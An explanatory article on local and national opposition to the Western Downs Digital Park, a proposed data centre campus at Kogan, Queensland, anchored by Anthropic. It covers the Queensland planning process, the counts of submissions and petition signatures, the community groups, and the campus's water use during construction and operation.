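# Community opposition to the Western Downs Digital Park, Anthropic's planned data centre in Queensland

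## The project, the place and who decides

The Western Downs Digital Park is a data centre campus that the Singapore company Zerra DC wants to build at Kogan, in the farming and energy country of southern Queensland, Australia. The American AI company Anthropic, maker of the Claude chatbot, signed a lease there in September 2026 and would be its anchor tenant, the main customer whose rent makes the campus worth building. The application reached the local council in August. Almost everyone who lodged a formal comment objected or asked for a delay, and on 27 November the Queensland government ordered the council to hold its decision for 60 business days. Constantin reported in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (2026) that the order pushes any ruling into 2027. As of early December, the council had not decided.

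A data centre is a building full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. An AI data centre holds many thousands of specialised chips, packed closely and running hard for most of the day. The chips are used for training, which produces a new model by passing huge amounts of data through it, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer users' requests. 李, citing Reuters, reported in *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, a Chinese-language article for the financial site Wallstreetcn, that the Kogan campus would mainly do inference. In either case, nearly all the electricity turns into heat that cooling equipment has to remove, which is why neighbours of such projects take an interest in power and water.

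### Why a developer would choose Kogan

The site is at 1933 Dalby-Kogan Road, about 37 kilometres north-west of the town of Dalby and 250 kilometres from Brisbane, the state capital. It covers 725.5 hectares, and its main attraction is the electricity infrastructure on and around it. According to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026), which covers the application in detail, the Braemar transmission substation is about 600 metres to the south. A 275-kilovolt line crosses the western part of the property, and the gas-fired Braemar, Braemar 2 and Darling Downs power stations are close by. Craze (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West*, also lists the coal-fired Kogan Creek power station nearby.

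A campus this large needs more power than a country town's local lines can supply, so it has to connect to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity between regions. The Kogan site is a few hundred metres from that network, while a developer starting far away would face the cost and delay of new lines. Zerra DC proposes its own switching stations at 275 and 330 kilovolts, with smaller substations and underground cables carrying power to the buildings.

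In an August 2026 guide to Queensland planning law, the law firm Gadens lists relatively low land costs, growing renewable generation and good connectivity among the state's attractions for data centre developers. w.media describes the project as part of a wider shift of AI computing from Sydney and Melbourne towards the places that generate power, and names Iren and Firmus as operators that have already done the same.

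Wambo Cattle Company currently runs a 24,000-head feedlot on the site. Whiteman's CNN report, *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust as it eyes its Australian AI debut* (2026), describes 16,000 cattle standing in it at feeding time. According to the application, the land is in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, a zone for major industry that needs to be kept away from homes and other sensitive uses. News reports about farmland and planning documents about an industrial precinct therefore refer to the same land.

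### The plan before the council

Zerra DC would build four data centre buildings, each with a computing load of 360 megawatts, for a total of 1.44 gigawatts. Computing load is the power the computers draw, excluding cooling and everything else on the site. Australia's 163 operating data centres have a combined capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts, according to Reuters figures that Constantin relayed, so the finished campus would equal about nine-tenths of the country's current capacity.

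Construction would take four to six years in four stages, and the developer plans to open the first part in 2027. The first stage would contain a large substation, a battery-backed power system and one building with 36,000 square metres of data centre floor (Oladimeji, 2026, *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia*). The other three buildings would each have the same floor area. The application also covers internal roads, a concrete batching plant and a temporary village for up to 1,500 construction workers.

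The documents give different final sizes for the campus. Most describe four buildings, but w.media found an engineering report in the application that provides for six, with a computing load of 2.16 gigawatts, and asked the planning consultancy Urbis whether this was a later expansion or a mistake. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* treats the extra two as a possible later addition. Other news reports give 2.16 gigawatts as the peak demand of the four-building campus, which is a different quantity from computing load. The transport assessment explicitly limits the current proposal to 1,440 megawatts in four stages, and the council has to rule on that plan.

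### Developer, backers, landowner and tenant

The developer, Zerra DC, is applying through a project company, WDDP Pty Ltd, which is the applicant in the council's files. Wambo Cattle Company owns the land and has consented to the application. Macquarie Capital, part of the Australian financial group Macquarie, backs the development. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026), an investor newsletter that draws on the official registers, names another partner, Australian Data Centres, which is backed by the property group Dexus.

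Anthropic came to the project as a customer looking for space. In July the *Australian Financial Review* obtained confidential tender documents, and w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026) summarised its report: Anthropic wanted a partner who could deliver a campus of more than 1.4 gigawatts, with at least 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2027. The four buildings at Kogan come to almost exactly that size. On 16 September the Queensland premier, David Crisafulli, told parliament that Anthropic had signed "an historic agreement" that day for its first Australian data centre. (Some accounts date the news to 15 September, probably because it was still the 15th in the United States.)

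The evidence suggests that Anthropic will be an ordinary tenant, leasing from another company. A Reuters report published by Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), said that Anthropic would lease a data centre on the campus, and 李 relayed a further Reuters report that the lease was with Zerra DC. Two stories in The Queenslander from the news agency AAP describe the arrangement differently. *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) calls the campus a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic, while the earlier *Boom or bust?* (2026) refers to Anthropic's deal "with the Queensland government". Sean found that Anthropic had signed only for stage one, a quarter of the planned computing load, and that the lease still had conditions to meet. The deal also needs the consent of Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board.

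Whether Anthropic is a partner or a tenant affects who is responsible for what. A partner in a joint venture would share ownership of the campus and, usually, the cost of building it, while a tenant would pay rent to the owners. Anthropic is a tenant in its American venture with Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC, where the investors own and fund the buildings, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Still, Anthropic is more involved than most tenants of an unbuilt property. Its July tender offered to share development risk where a partner had not yet secured a site, and it responded to the state's order in a joint statement with the developer. Residents who direct their objections at Anthropic are addressing the customer the first stage depends on, though WDDP is the company seeking permission.

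### What it would cost, and whether it is the largest

Published reports give three figures for the project's cost. The "$32 million" in AAP's December story is an error for A$32 billion, the amount the agency had given in September. The other two figures are genuine but measure different things. Real Estate Source explains that A$31.9 billion is the reported value of the campus at full build-out, while A$14.5 billion is the construction cost in the economic assessment, before goods and services tax (about A$16 billion with it). Both figures had been published by 24 August, so the price did not double as planning progressed. The difference of about A$17 billion probably consists largely of computing equipment, which construction estimates tend to leave out, but the published accounts do not itemise it. It is also unclear from them whether "full build-out" means four buildings or six. The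 A$14.5 billion figure is a better guide to the building work the district would see than the larger figure, which suits a description of the whole investment.

Zerra DC's application presents the project as Australia's largest data centre campus. AAP and MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) call it the largest yet proposed, whereas Constantin, following Reuters, calls it "one of Australia's biggest". The main rival proposals are in Western Sydney. The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world's largest data centres?* called a 1 gigawatt centre planned near the new Western Sydney Airport Australia's largest. The Kemps Creek proposal, in the same part of the city, is 1.2 gigawatts, which is still smaller than Kogan's 1.44. The Kogan campus is therefore the largest proposed in Australia by planned computing load, if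 the others are measured the same way. Some developers quote total site power instead, which makes a campus look bigger.

Any description of the project as the largest data centre needs the word "proposed", because that record changes quickly. In 2021, AirTrunk announced a Sydney campus of just over 320 megawatts as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China. A single building at Kogan would exceed that capacity. The New South Wales government has since announced its approval of a A$3.1 billion centre at Marsden Park under the heading *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light*.

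### How a Queensland council decides

A project of this size goes to a rural council because Queensland has no separate route for data centres. New South Wales has a special state category for data centres above 15 megawatts, and the Kogan plan is almost 100 times that size. According to Gadens, Queensland councils fit data centres into uses that their planning schemes already define. WDDP has applied under "research and technology industry". The state can take a large project into its own process by declaring it a "coordinated project", but by August 2026 it had never done so for a data centre. Western Downs Regional Council, whose mayor is Andrew Smith, is therefore the assessment manager, which assesses the application and decides it.

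City of Gold Coast's *Development application process* sets out the sequence that all Queensland councils follow. The developer lodges a development application, the formal request for planning permission, with plans and technical reports. The council refers it to any other bodies the application affects, which may include state agencies, and can ask the developer for more information. Complex applications then go through public notification, when anyone may read the documents and send in a submission, a written comment. Western Downs Regional Council's *Frequently asked questions* explains that people there can do both through the council's online register. Once the comment period ends, the developer can respond to the submissions or amend the plans. The council then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Smith has said there is no deadline for this last step.

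The Kogan application falls under "impact assessment", which requires public notification and allows the council to consider any relevant matter, so objectors can raise housing or electricity as well as the design of the buildings. Some other applications go through "code assessment", in which a council checks the proposal against written standards and neighbours have no formal say.

Objections do not automatically stop a project, although they may count in the review, according to EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026). A council could lawfully approve a plan that nearly every submitter opposed if it judged that the plan met the planning tests or that conditions could deal with the problems. Arguments in favour do not settle the decision either. Smith, who was enthusiastic about the project in September, told AAP: "We can't approve or not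 approve the development on the amount of jobs".

Anyone who lodged a "properly made" submission, meaning one that met the formal requirements and arrived in time, can appeal the council's decision to the Planning and Environment Court. Gadens stresses that this is a low bar, because the person need not show any particular harm. The developer can also appeal, and the courts can separately review whether the council acted lawfully. With hundreds of submissions on file, a council approval could easily lead to litigation, a risk Gadens warns developers about where opponents are organised. These rights apply under the ordinary council process. In 2026 Queensland was preparing rules that would move data centre approvals to the state, which may also change who can appeal.

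The federal government ran a separate and much narrower check. Under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act, developers refer large projects to the national regulator, which considers the likely effect on matters the Act protects, such as threatened species and listed wetlands. On 25 November the National Environmental Protection Agency decided that the Western Downs Digital Park was "not a controlled action". According to Sean, who counted 58 days from referral to decision, this means the agency thought a significant impact on those matters unlikely and required no further assessment. AAP and MacroBusiness both overstated the result by calling it an environmental approval, since the project never went through a full federal assessment. The check did not cover power prices, rents or traffic, and the decision does not bind the council.

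### August to December 2026

- **16 August:** Western Downs Regional Council receives the development application from WDDP.
- **16 September:** Anthropic signs its lease, and Premier Crisafulli announces it in parliament.
- **28 September:** The federal environmental referral begins.
- **11 November:** The period for public submissions closes.
- **25 November:** The national regulator decides that the project needs no further federal assessment.
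- **27 November:** Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie directs the council to hold its decision for 60 business days.
- **1 December:** Mayor Smith backs the order. AAP reports that the developer, Anthropic and the community group Western Downs Says Pause have welcomed it too.

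## Who objected and what they asked for

Opposition to the campus began before Anthropic signed its lease. A petition against the project started gathering signatures in August, the month the council received the application. EconoTimes reported that concern grew in mid-September, once people learned who the anchor tenant would be, but gave no figures. Most of the recorded objections concern water, electricity, noise, roads and housing, and would apply to any campus of this size, whoever rented it. The objectors differ more over the remedy. Some want the project stopped, while others want it held until somebody answers their questions or writes rules for it. The published figures do not separate the two groups.

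### The local groups

Two community groups have spoken for local opponents in the national press. One of them, Western Downs Says Pause, wants the project delayed, and its representative Angela Prenzler welcomed the state's freeze. In a statement quoted by The Queenslander, she called the campus one of the biggest industrial projects in Australia's history and said there was "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or reduce its effects. Her reasoning implies a pause until such legislation exists, which could take much longer than 60 business days. She did not say in those remarks whether the group would accept the campus afterwards.

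Prenzler's point about the law holds for Kogan if it refers only to law specific to data centres. General planning law covers the campus, but the council has no standard written for data centres, such as a limit on water use, for assessing the application. If it decided now, it would have to devise its own conditions for the largest data centre yet proposed in Australia.

There is a fair argument against making the developer, Zerra DC, wait for legislation. It applied under the existing law and could reasonably expect a decision under that law. It also has a 2027 opening date to meet and a tenant that wants capacity quickly. If the wait is open-ended, Zerra DC could lose its tenant even if no one refuses the project.

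According to The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was trying in late August to get the states to agree to national requirements on where data centres could go and how much renewable electricity they had to add to the grid. Premier Crisafulli had vowed to fight the renewable requirement. A resident who asked the council that month to wait for rules could point to a real proposal, but it was unclear when it would take effect or whether Queensland would go along with it.

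The spokesperson for the second group, Save Our Darling Downs, is Liza Balmain, a farmer. She told The Queenslander in September that she was alarmed by the amount of energy and water the campus would need. She wanted to know exactly where the water would come from and how the developer would power the site, and she pointed out that a growing population would need water too. She did not call for the council to refuse the project, although she clearly leaned towards slowing it down.

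She thought more people would have been alarmed if five good seasons since the drought that preceded the 2019–20 bushfires had not made them complacent, just as an El Niño, the Pacific weather pattern that tends to bring dry conditions to eastern Australia, was setting in. In the middle of that drought, she thought, there would have been "more willingness to put the brakes on". When Whiteman drove to the site with the mayor in October, it rained for the first time in months. The dry spell may have added to the objections, which reached the hundreds by the time comments closed in November, but the published accounts do not show whether the weather prompted anyone to object.

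### Campaigners from outside the district

The Climate Council, a national advocacy organisation, criticised the project the day after the premier announced it, mainly over the electricity it would use and the resulting emissions. The council later worked with the Carbon Zero Initiative to estimate the pollution that nine proposed data centres could cause if governments let them run without renewable energy requirements, as AAP's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026) reported. Because the estimate assumes no such requirements, it is an argument for introducing them, and the Climate Council might object much less to a campus that ran on new wind and solar power.

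In August the Australian Greens called for an immediate moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centre approvals, to last until federal parliament had properly scrutinised the industry, as Cameron Smith (2026) reported in *Greens call for data centre moratorium as Hunter proposals progress* for the radio station 2NM. The party's campaign page, *Moratorium on AI Data Centres Now* (Australian Greens, 2026), says that "we need to take the time to get this right". The demand is not specific to Kogan, but it would apply there because it covers the whole country.

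Other campaigners use "moratorium" to mean something more permanent. Hundreds of people rallied at Parramatta in Western Sydney on 5 December, and one of them, Paddy Gibson, told AAP: "We want to stop them nationwide. We want a moratorium." Gibson belongs to Stop the Cooks River AI Project, whose pressure led the property company Stockland to drop a data centre at Arncliffe, in Sydney, in November. He said the rally was partly a response to accusations of nimbyism, and that the protesters opposed building data centres at all, whether in crowded suburbs or in the regions.

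That position bears on Kogan because a city objector with a purely local complaint might suggest building somewhere like it instead. It also differs greatly from what Prenzler and Balmain have asked for. People came to the rally from across New South Wales, and AAP's account mentions no group from the Western Downs. Gibson's demand is therefore not evidence of what the Queensland objectors want, though some people at Kogan may not be content with a pause.

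### Farmers on both sides

Farm organisations have been more cautious than the local groups. Before WDDP lodged its application, the trade publication Grain Central asked the state farming bodies about data centres. AgForce, which represents Queensland's rural producers, replied that its land use committee had not yet settled a policy. Hamish McIntyre, president of the National Farmers' Federation, took no side, saying that proposals to convert productive farmland "must be assessed carefully" for their effects on food production, water and energy.

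By late August AgForce had a more definite worry about a different matter. Beef Central's *AgForce demands water, biosecurity and landholder protections be written into law* (2026) reported its concern that a proposed state law on critical minerals could allow compulsory acquisition of land for other kinds of project, including wind farms and data centres. The Kogan site is not being acquired this way, as its owner, Wambo Cattle Company, has agreed to the application. There are therefore farming interests on both sides of the dispute, since Wambo stands to gain from the project and Balmain is its best-known farming critic.

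### What 598 submissions can show

The council had received 598 submissions on the project by 11 November. Of these, 595 (99.5%) either opposed the project or asked for a delay until the developer had met certain environmental requirements. Two supported it and one was neutral. The figures come from a filing made on Zerra DC's behalf, which Reuters reported on 20 November in *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026).

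The count of 595 comes from the developer's side and is unlikely to be an exaggeration, because Zerra DC had no reason to make the opposition look larger than it was. However, the filing groups people who never want a data centre at Kogan with people who want an environmental study finished first, so the total doesn't show how many wanted an outright refusal. The accurate description is "595 objections or requests for delay", and shortening it to "595 objections" is misleading.

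The delay described in the filing also differs from the one Prenzler's argument implies. She wants new law, whereas these submitters wanted the developer to clear environmental hurdles it already faced. One of those was probably the federal referral, which was still open when the comment period ended. If so, the regulator removed the obstacle some of them had named when it decided on 25 November, two weeks after comments closed, that the project needed no further federal assessment. They may still have been dissatisfied, since the federal check did not cover most of what people had complained about.

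People who expect to lose something from a development have more reason to write to the council than those who are mildly pleased or indifferent, so submissions don't represent the public as a whole. A submission also carries a right of appeal, which gives residents who fear an approval a further reason to write. Someone who hopes for jobs may assume that the developer will argue the case, and may not bother. Almost nobody in favour made a submission, but we can't infer from this how many people support the project. The mayor, for one, was excited about it in September.

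Anyone can comment on a Queensland development application, and the published totals do not show where the submitters live. They sort submissions by position, but do not show how many came from neighbouring landholders, Traditional Owners, unions or people in other states. Reuters' headline attributes the opposition to "residents", which is probably true of most submitters, but the count alone does not establish it.

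Even if each of the 598 submissions on the data centre came from a different local person, they would represent about 1.6% of the population. This estimate uses figures from an earlier dispute in Dalby, where opponents of a cultural and tourism centre that the council planned for a town park petitioned the state parliament in 2025. They complained in the petition, Queensland Parliament's *Compel Western Downs Regional Council to ask residents whether Thomas Jack Park* (2025), that only 747 residents had answered the council's survey, "just 2% of the population". Those figures imply a population of roughly 37,000, or anywhere from 30,000 to 50,000 if the 2% is rounded.

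The Dalby petitioners argued that such a small response could not establish public consent. By the same reasoning, 598 submissions cannot establish that the district as a whole rejects the data centre. But they are better evidence of strong feeling than the same number of survey answers, because a submission takes more effort. The writer has to find the application, work out what to say and meet the formal requirements before the deadline. Several hundred people did that for a project in a thinly populated district, and nearly all opposed it or wanted it delayed.

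### The petition

The Queenslander reported that a petition opposing the data centre had almost 25,000 signatures by 1 December, and that Prenzler had urged the state government to listen to locals. The total is hard to interpret because the article did not specify who had set up the petition, which website hosted it or whether signers had to give an address.

A substantial share of the 25,000 signers almost certainly live outside the Western Downs. The district has about 37,000 people, so 25,000 would be two-thirds of the population, children included, or about nine in ten adults if three-quarters of residents are adults. The fight over the Dalby park was bitter enough to reach the state parliament, yet its opponents reported a little over 1,100 signatures on their petition to the council. Their later petition to parliament, which was open only to Queensland residents, collected 338.

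Online petitions against data centres attract wide support. A Change.org page titled *no data centres in australia nz* groups campaigns from Melbourne, Lane Cove in Sydney, Queensland and Invercargill in New Zealand, and gives a combined total of more than 35,000 supporters. It does not name the Western Downs petition, so it is unclear whether the two totals overlap.

Signatures from elsewhere still have some meaning, because electricity prices and emissions affect people well beyond Kogan, and the state government has to answer to voters in Brisbane as well as Dalby. However, the petition cannot substitute for a vote of the host community. Signing it also takes very little time and gives the signer no right of appeal.

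The evidence indicates that people who took part in the official process were overwhelmingly against approval on the existing terms, but it is unclear whether most residents agree with them. The Queenslander's September and December reports on the dispute cite no representative poll. A poll of randomly selected Western Downs residents, including those who had not written to the council, would help answer that, and it could offer refusal, delay and approval with conditions as separate answers.

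### Where the distrust comes from

In an October report for CNN, Whiteman described Anthropic as tapping "a deep well of distrust". The objectors' remarks suggest that some of this distrust is about having to rely on politicians' assurances. Balmain complained in The Queenslander that "it's all being based on assurances from the premier and the council". Before anyone had shown her how water and power would be taken care of, the politicians promoting the investment were asking her to accept that they would be. Mayor Smith was relying on assurances too. "We're being told 1000 jobs or more, permanently", he said in the same article.

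Some of the bad feeling towards the council predates the data centre. Not long before the data centre application, opponents of the Dalby cultural centre told parliament that the council had ignored the signatures they presented in April 2024 and was going ahead without clear public consent. The minister who replied for the Queensland Government (2025), Ann Leahy, acknowledged a "robust debate" in the community but told them that the matter was "a council decision", and their complaint achieved nothing. No published account connects this dispute with the one over Kogan, and the two groups of opponents may have few members in common.

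Coal seam gas is another plausible but unproven influence. Companies have extracted it on and around Western Downs farms for well over a decade by drilling wells and pumping water out of underground coal, amid long arguments about groundwater and access to land. A farmer who has been through that might well be wary of another large industry that promises to look after the water. But neither Balmain nor Prenzler mentioned gas in the remarks that The Queenslander printed, and the experience could also make residents more open to the data centre, since the gas industry brought income and made large energy projects familiar.

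Similar distrust exists outside the Western Downs. The organisers of *no data centres in australia nz* complain of projects approved with little consultation in places that have no gas wells and no connection with this council. The complaint only partly fits Kogan, where the council has approved nothing and the public had a formal chance to comment. But that chance came after the developer had chosen the site and drawn up the plans, and the premier celebrated the deal with Anthropic in parliament eight weeks before comments closed. Residents could reasonably have wondered how much they could still influence.

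### How the developer and Anthropic replied

In a filing made on its behalf, Zerra DC conceded that "a significant number of submissions raise reasonable matters", and listed water, power, noise, roads, housing and the size of the project. This admission makes it harder for the developer to argue later that the concerns were frivolous or irrelevant to planning.

A spokesperson told Reuters that the company took the submissions seriously and was expanding its community engagement. It also planned to report the changes that the public had demanded, but the spokesperson named none that it had decided to make. The company can still amend its plans.

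The spokesperson said the submissions "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops". That may be about right for those who asked for a delay, but it is a generous reading of the rest, because people who want the council to refuse the campus are not asking for a say in how it develops. Wider consultation could help with the design of the buildings, the traffic or the timing of construction, but it would do little for people who don't want the campus built at all.

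Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters reported the count the day after the company's shares began trading in New York. In their joint statement of 1 December, Anthropic and Zerra DC welcomed the freeze and said they were confident about continuing to work with the state and the council. They called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure and promised local people "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home".

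## Water: how much the project would use and where it would come from

Liza Balmain's first question about the campus was where its water would come from. Zerra DC has a reasonable answer for the finished campus, because the planned cooling system would evaporate almost no water. Its answer is much weaker for the four to six years of construction, when daily use would be about 30 times higher.

### How cooling uses water

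Many data centres use water because evaporation removes heat cheaply. In a cooling tower, warm water from the computer halls trickles down through a stream of air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest, and pumps return the cooled water to the halls. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates and occasionally drain some of what remains, because minerals build up in it.

Cooling a campus the size of Kogan's by evaporation would take about 52 megalitres of water a day at full load. Each litre that evaporates absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a megawatt of computers gives off 86,400 megajoules a day, so each of the planned 1,440 megawatts would need about 36 kilolitres a day. The total is high but believable, since the Water Services Association of Australia puts the use of some large data centres at up to 40 megalitres a day, according to AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs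 safety pact with Australia*. Over a year, the campus would use almost 19,000 megalitres. Western Downs Regional Council estimates in *New Bulk Water Source* that all the region's water entitlements together yield less than 244,000 megalitres a year, so the campus would take about 8% of the total.

Some operators evaporate water only in hot weather. Microsoft's existing Australian data centres use direct evaporative cooling, in which fans draw outside air through wet pads and into the building. They need water for this less than 5% of the year (Microsoft, 2025), because the outside air is usually cool enough without it.

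Craze reported that Zerra DC's website describes the Kogan design as "100 per cent air-cooled", yet the application also includes 26.9 megalitres of water for the cooling system. The two are compatible, because an air-cooled site can still use liquid to carry heat away from the chips. Arup's *Data Centre Futures* explains that blowing air over computers works less well as operators pack them more densely, which pushes developers towards liquid cooling. In newer systems, pipes carry liquid directly to the chips and around a sealed loop, which the University of Melbourne's *What AI data centres really mean for Australia’s water supply* compares to a car radiator. The operator fills the loop once and the same water keeps circulating. At Kogan, "air-cooled" therefore probably describes the last step, when fans blow outside air across coils to remove the heat without evaporating water.

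However, air cooling uses more electricity. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, which a dry coil can't do. On a hot day, an air-cooled plant may therefore need chillers, large refrigeration machines whose compressors use a lot of electricity. Cundall's *Rethinking cooling strategies for Australian data centres* warns that chilled-water loops can raise a site's electrical load, but still recommends air-cooled chillers as a better option where water is scarce.

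It is hard to tell how much extra power Kogan would need. The reported peak demand of 2.16 gigawatts would leave 0.72 gigawatts for cooling and everything else, unless 2.16 gigawatts is the computing load of a six-building campus. Generating the extra electricity can also use water, as the University of Melbourne article points out. A coal-fired power station with cooling towers evaporates a lot of water, while wind and solar farms need very little. Some of the water saved at Kogan could therefore evaporate at a power station instead.

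### The application's figures

According to Craze, the application puts water use at about 522 kilolitres a day during construction and 16.5 kilolitres a day once the campus is complete. Between these two stages, the developer cleans the new pipes and fills the cooling system, a step called the "flush-and-fill".

For scale, the table compares these amounts with the extra drinking water that Western Downs Regional Council is planning for Dalby, the nearest large town. The council's *Dalby Water Project* puts the first phase at 2.2 megalitres a day.

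| Stage | Daily use | Total | Compared with Dalby's planned extra supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 522 kilolitres | about 190 megalitres a year | 24% |
| First flush and fill | one-off | 26.9 megalitres | 12 days' supply |
| Operation | 16.5 kilolitres | about 6 megalitres a year | under 1% |

The first fill equals about four and a half years of operating use. A year of construction at the full daily rate would use as much water as 32 years of operation. At that rate, the whole building programme would use 760 to 1,140 megalitres, although crews are unlikely to need the full amount every day.

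The operating figure is very small for an industrial site. The Water Services Association's comparison implies that an Australian home uses about 500 litres a day, so the campus would need about as much water as 33 homes. The figure may be too low, since it comes to 16.5 litres a day for each of the 1,000 permanent workers Mayor Smith was told to expect, enough to flush a toilet a few times. Either far fewer people would be on site each day, or the developer is counting on recycled water to cover part of their needs.

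The proposed Kemps Creek campus in Western Sydney provides a second check on Zerra DC's figure. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported an estimate of 22.4 megalitres a year for the 1.2-gigawatt campus. At the same rate, Kogan would use 26.9 megalitres a year, coincidentally the same amount as the first fill. That is more than four times Zerra DC's figure, but only about 74 kilolitres a day, or 3% of Dalby's extra supply. Even if the developer's figure is too low by that much, the finished campus would not be a large water user.

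Changing the cooling method would affect water use far more. If Kogan used evaporation at full load for even 5% of the year, it could need more than 900 megalitres annually, over 150 times the application's figure. Residents have good reason to want any approval to require the air-cooled design and cap water use. Otherwise they would be relying on the developer to keep that design even after a few hot summers.

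The cattle feedlot now on the site almost certainly uses more water than the finished data centre would. If each animal drinks about 40 litres a day, a plausible figure for feedlot cattle, the 16,000 that Whiteman saw there would need 640 kilolitres a day, nearly 40 times the campus's operating use. At its full capacity of 24,000 cattle, the feedlot would need 960 kilolitres a day. Under the application, the data centre would replace the feedlot, so water use on the property would probably fall in the long run. However, the region might save no water if Wambo Cattle Company moved the animals elsewhere in the district or another business took over the water.

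### Rainwater and a dam in a drought

The developer would prefer to supply the finished campus with rainwater, supplemented by on-site recycling and an existing dam. The quantities are small enough for this to work, even in a district that had a drought in 2019. If each building's 36,000 square metres of data centre floor were on one level, the four roofs would collect 6 megalitres a year from 42 millimetres of rain, before losses. Two-storey buildings would have half the roof area and need 84 millimetres. Dalby averages roughly 600 millimetres a year, and even a severe drought year usually brings more than 84.

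The harder problem is storing enough water to last through a long dry spell. The campus would use about 3 megalitres in six months without rain, slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. Covered tanks could hold that much. An open farm dam is less dependable because it loses water to evaporation in dry weather, when the campus would need it. The council could reasonably ask for enough tank storage to get through a drought, which would be a minor expense on an A$14.5 billion building project.

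Balmain's warning about drought is therefore a much stronger objection to building the campus than to running it. Rainwater harvesting can't supply the first building site because there are no roofs yet to collect the rain. One finished roof of 36,000 square metres would catch about 22 megalitres in an average year, around a ninth of the annual construction demand. Dry weather also tends to raise that demand because crews have to spray more water on roads and bare ground to keep the dust down.

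The El Niño that began in 2026 could be over before heavy construction begins, because these events usually fade after about a year and the state's order has pushed the council's decision into 2027. It could still leave dams and soils dry when work starts. The project would take four to six years to build, so there is also a fair chance of another drought before it is finished.

### Where the construction water would come from

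Craze's account of the application gives sources for the operating water but not for the 522 kilolitres a day during construction. This is the largest gap in the developer's case, and the low operating figure doesn't resolve it.

The construction figure may also leave out the water used in the temporary workers' village. At 200 litres per person a day, a full village of 1,500 workers would use 300 kilolitres a day for washing, cooking and laundry. If the 522 kilolitres includes that water, less than half would be left for concrete, dust control and earthworks. If it doesn't, the daily total would be above 800 kilolitres.

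Closed cooling loops need very pure, demineralised water, according to GHD's *Water considerations for data centre development*, and treating water to that standard leaves a waste stream containing the impurities. If the 26.9 megalitres for the first fill refers to treated water, the developer would have to start with more than that. It would also need somewhere to put the waste and the dirty water from flushing the pipes.

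The region has enough water in total, but others already hold the rights to it. Even at the full daily rate, construction would take less than 0.1% of what the region's entitlements yield each year. The entitlements nominally total 400,000 megalitres a year, well above the estimated yield. The council says there is no unallocated surface water, and that groundwater is limited and expensive to reach. It adds that some projects have had to trade for water or withdraw, and that 65% of businesses in a survey said water was limiting their growth.

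The council published these statements on a page where it lobbies for new water infrastructure, such as the long-proposed Nathan Dam, so it has an incentive to stress the shortage. They still make the objectors' worries harder for the data centre's supporters to dismiss, because the council also has to assess the application.

Zerra DC could buy water from an existing holder, sink a bore or take treated water from the gas fields. It could also use the feedlot's own supply, since 16,000 cattle probably drink more each day than construction would need. That would depend on whether the feedlot closes before the work starts and whether its water rights allow the new use. Buying water might worsen shortages for others, because a company building a campus this large could easily outbid a farmer in a dry year.

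### Dalby's supply and a larger population

Dalby has little water to spare. The town has historically relied on groundwater from the Condamine Alluvium, a shallow aquifer along the Condamine River, because the nearby Loudoun Weir is unreliable. The council began its upgrade after recognising that both groundwater and surface water yields were declining. The new plant will draw on a deep bore into the Great Artesian Basin and on new bores in the alluvium. Tests at both have gone well, but part of the extra supply will still come from the aquifer whose yields have been declining.

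The extra water would also come too late for most of the work on the data centre's first building. The council plans to start procuring the treatment plant in 2027 and finish it in 2028, subject to approvals, while Zerra DC wants to open the building in 2027. Any town water the developer brought in before the plant was finished would come from the existing supply.

In April 2026 the council announced that the state had contributed A$4.17 million to the upgrade. Western Downs Regional Council's *Water supply upgrade supported by State funding boost* (2026) explains that the grant goes towards a A$15.8 million set of evaporation ponds, which will hold salty waste from the treatment plants. The upgrade needs the ponds, but they produce no drinking water. Craze mentioned the grant alongside WDDP's application, but it is poor evidence that the government was preparing Dalby's supply for the data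 centre, because construction was well under way four months before the council received the application. The upgrade does allow for "future industry growth", though, and a data centre might benefit from it later.

Balmain's point about a growing population still applies even if the campus itself uses little water. If the project brought 1,000 new households to the area, they would use about 500 kilolitres a day, about 30 times as much as the campus. They would also take up more than two-thirds of the 1,400 additional homes that the Dalby upgrade is meant to support. The figure of 1,000 households is a high estimate, because some jobs would go to people who already live in the district. But even half that growth would take up water capacity the council had planned for other newcomers, and the council says several smaller towns in the region can't support more people without a new source of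 water.

### Toowoomba's move on drinking water

Councillors in neighbouring Toowoomba, east of the Western Downs, voted unanimously on 18 August 2026 to have a policy drafted that would ban data centres from running on drinking water from the town network. The vote came two days after the Kogan application arrived in Dalby. W.Media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* (2026) reported that the draft is due by February 2027. Toowoomba was receiving about two enquiries a week from data centre developers. Its deputy mayor, Rebecca Vonhoff, said that without a policy the council would not be "in a legally defensible position" to make them use recycled water.

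Vonhoff stressed that the council was not opposing data centres, and the motion does not address energy or jobs. She said some large operators had welcomed the clarity. She also praised an existing data centre at Wellcamp, near Toowoomba, for its closed-loop cooling, which is similar in principle to Zerra DC's proposal.

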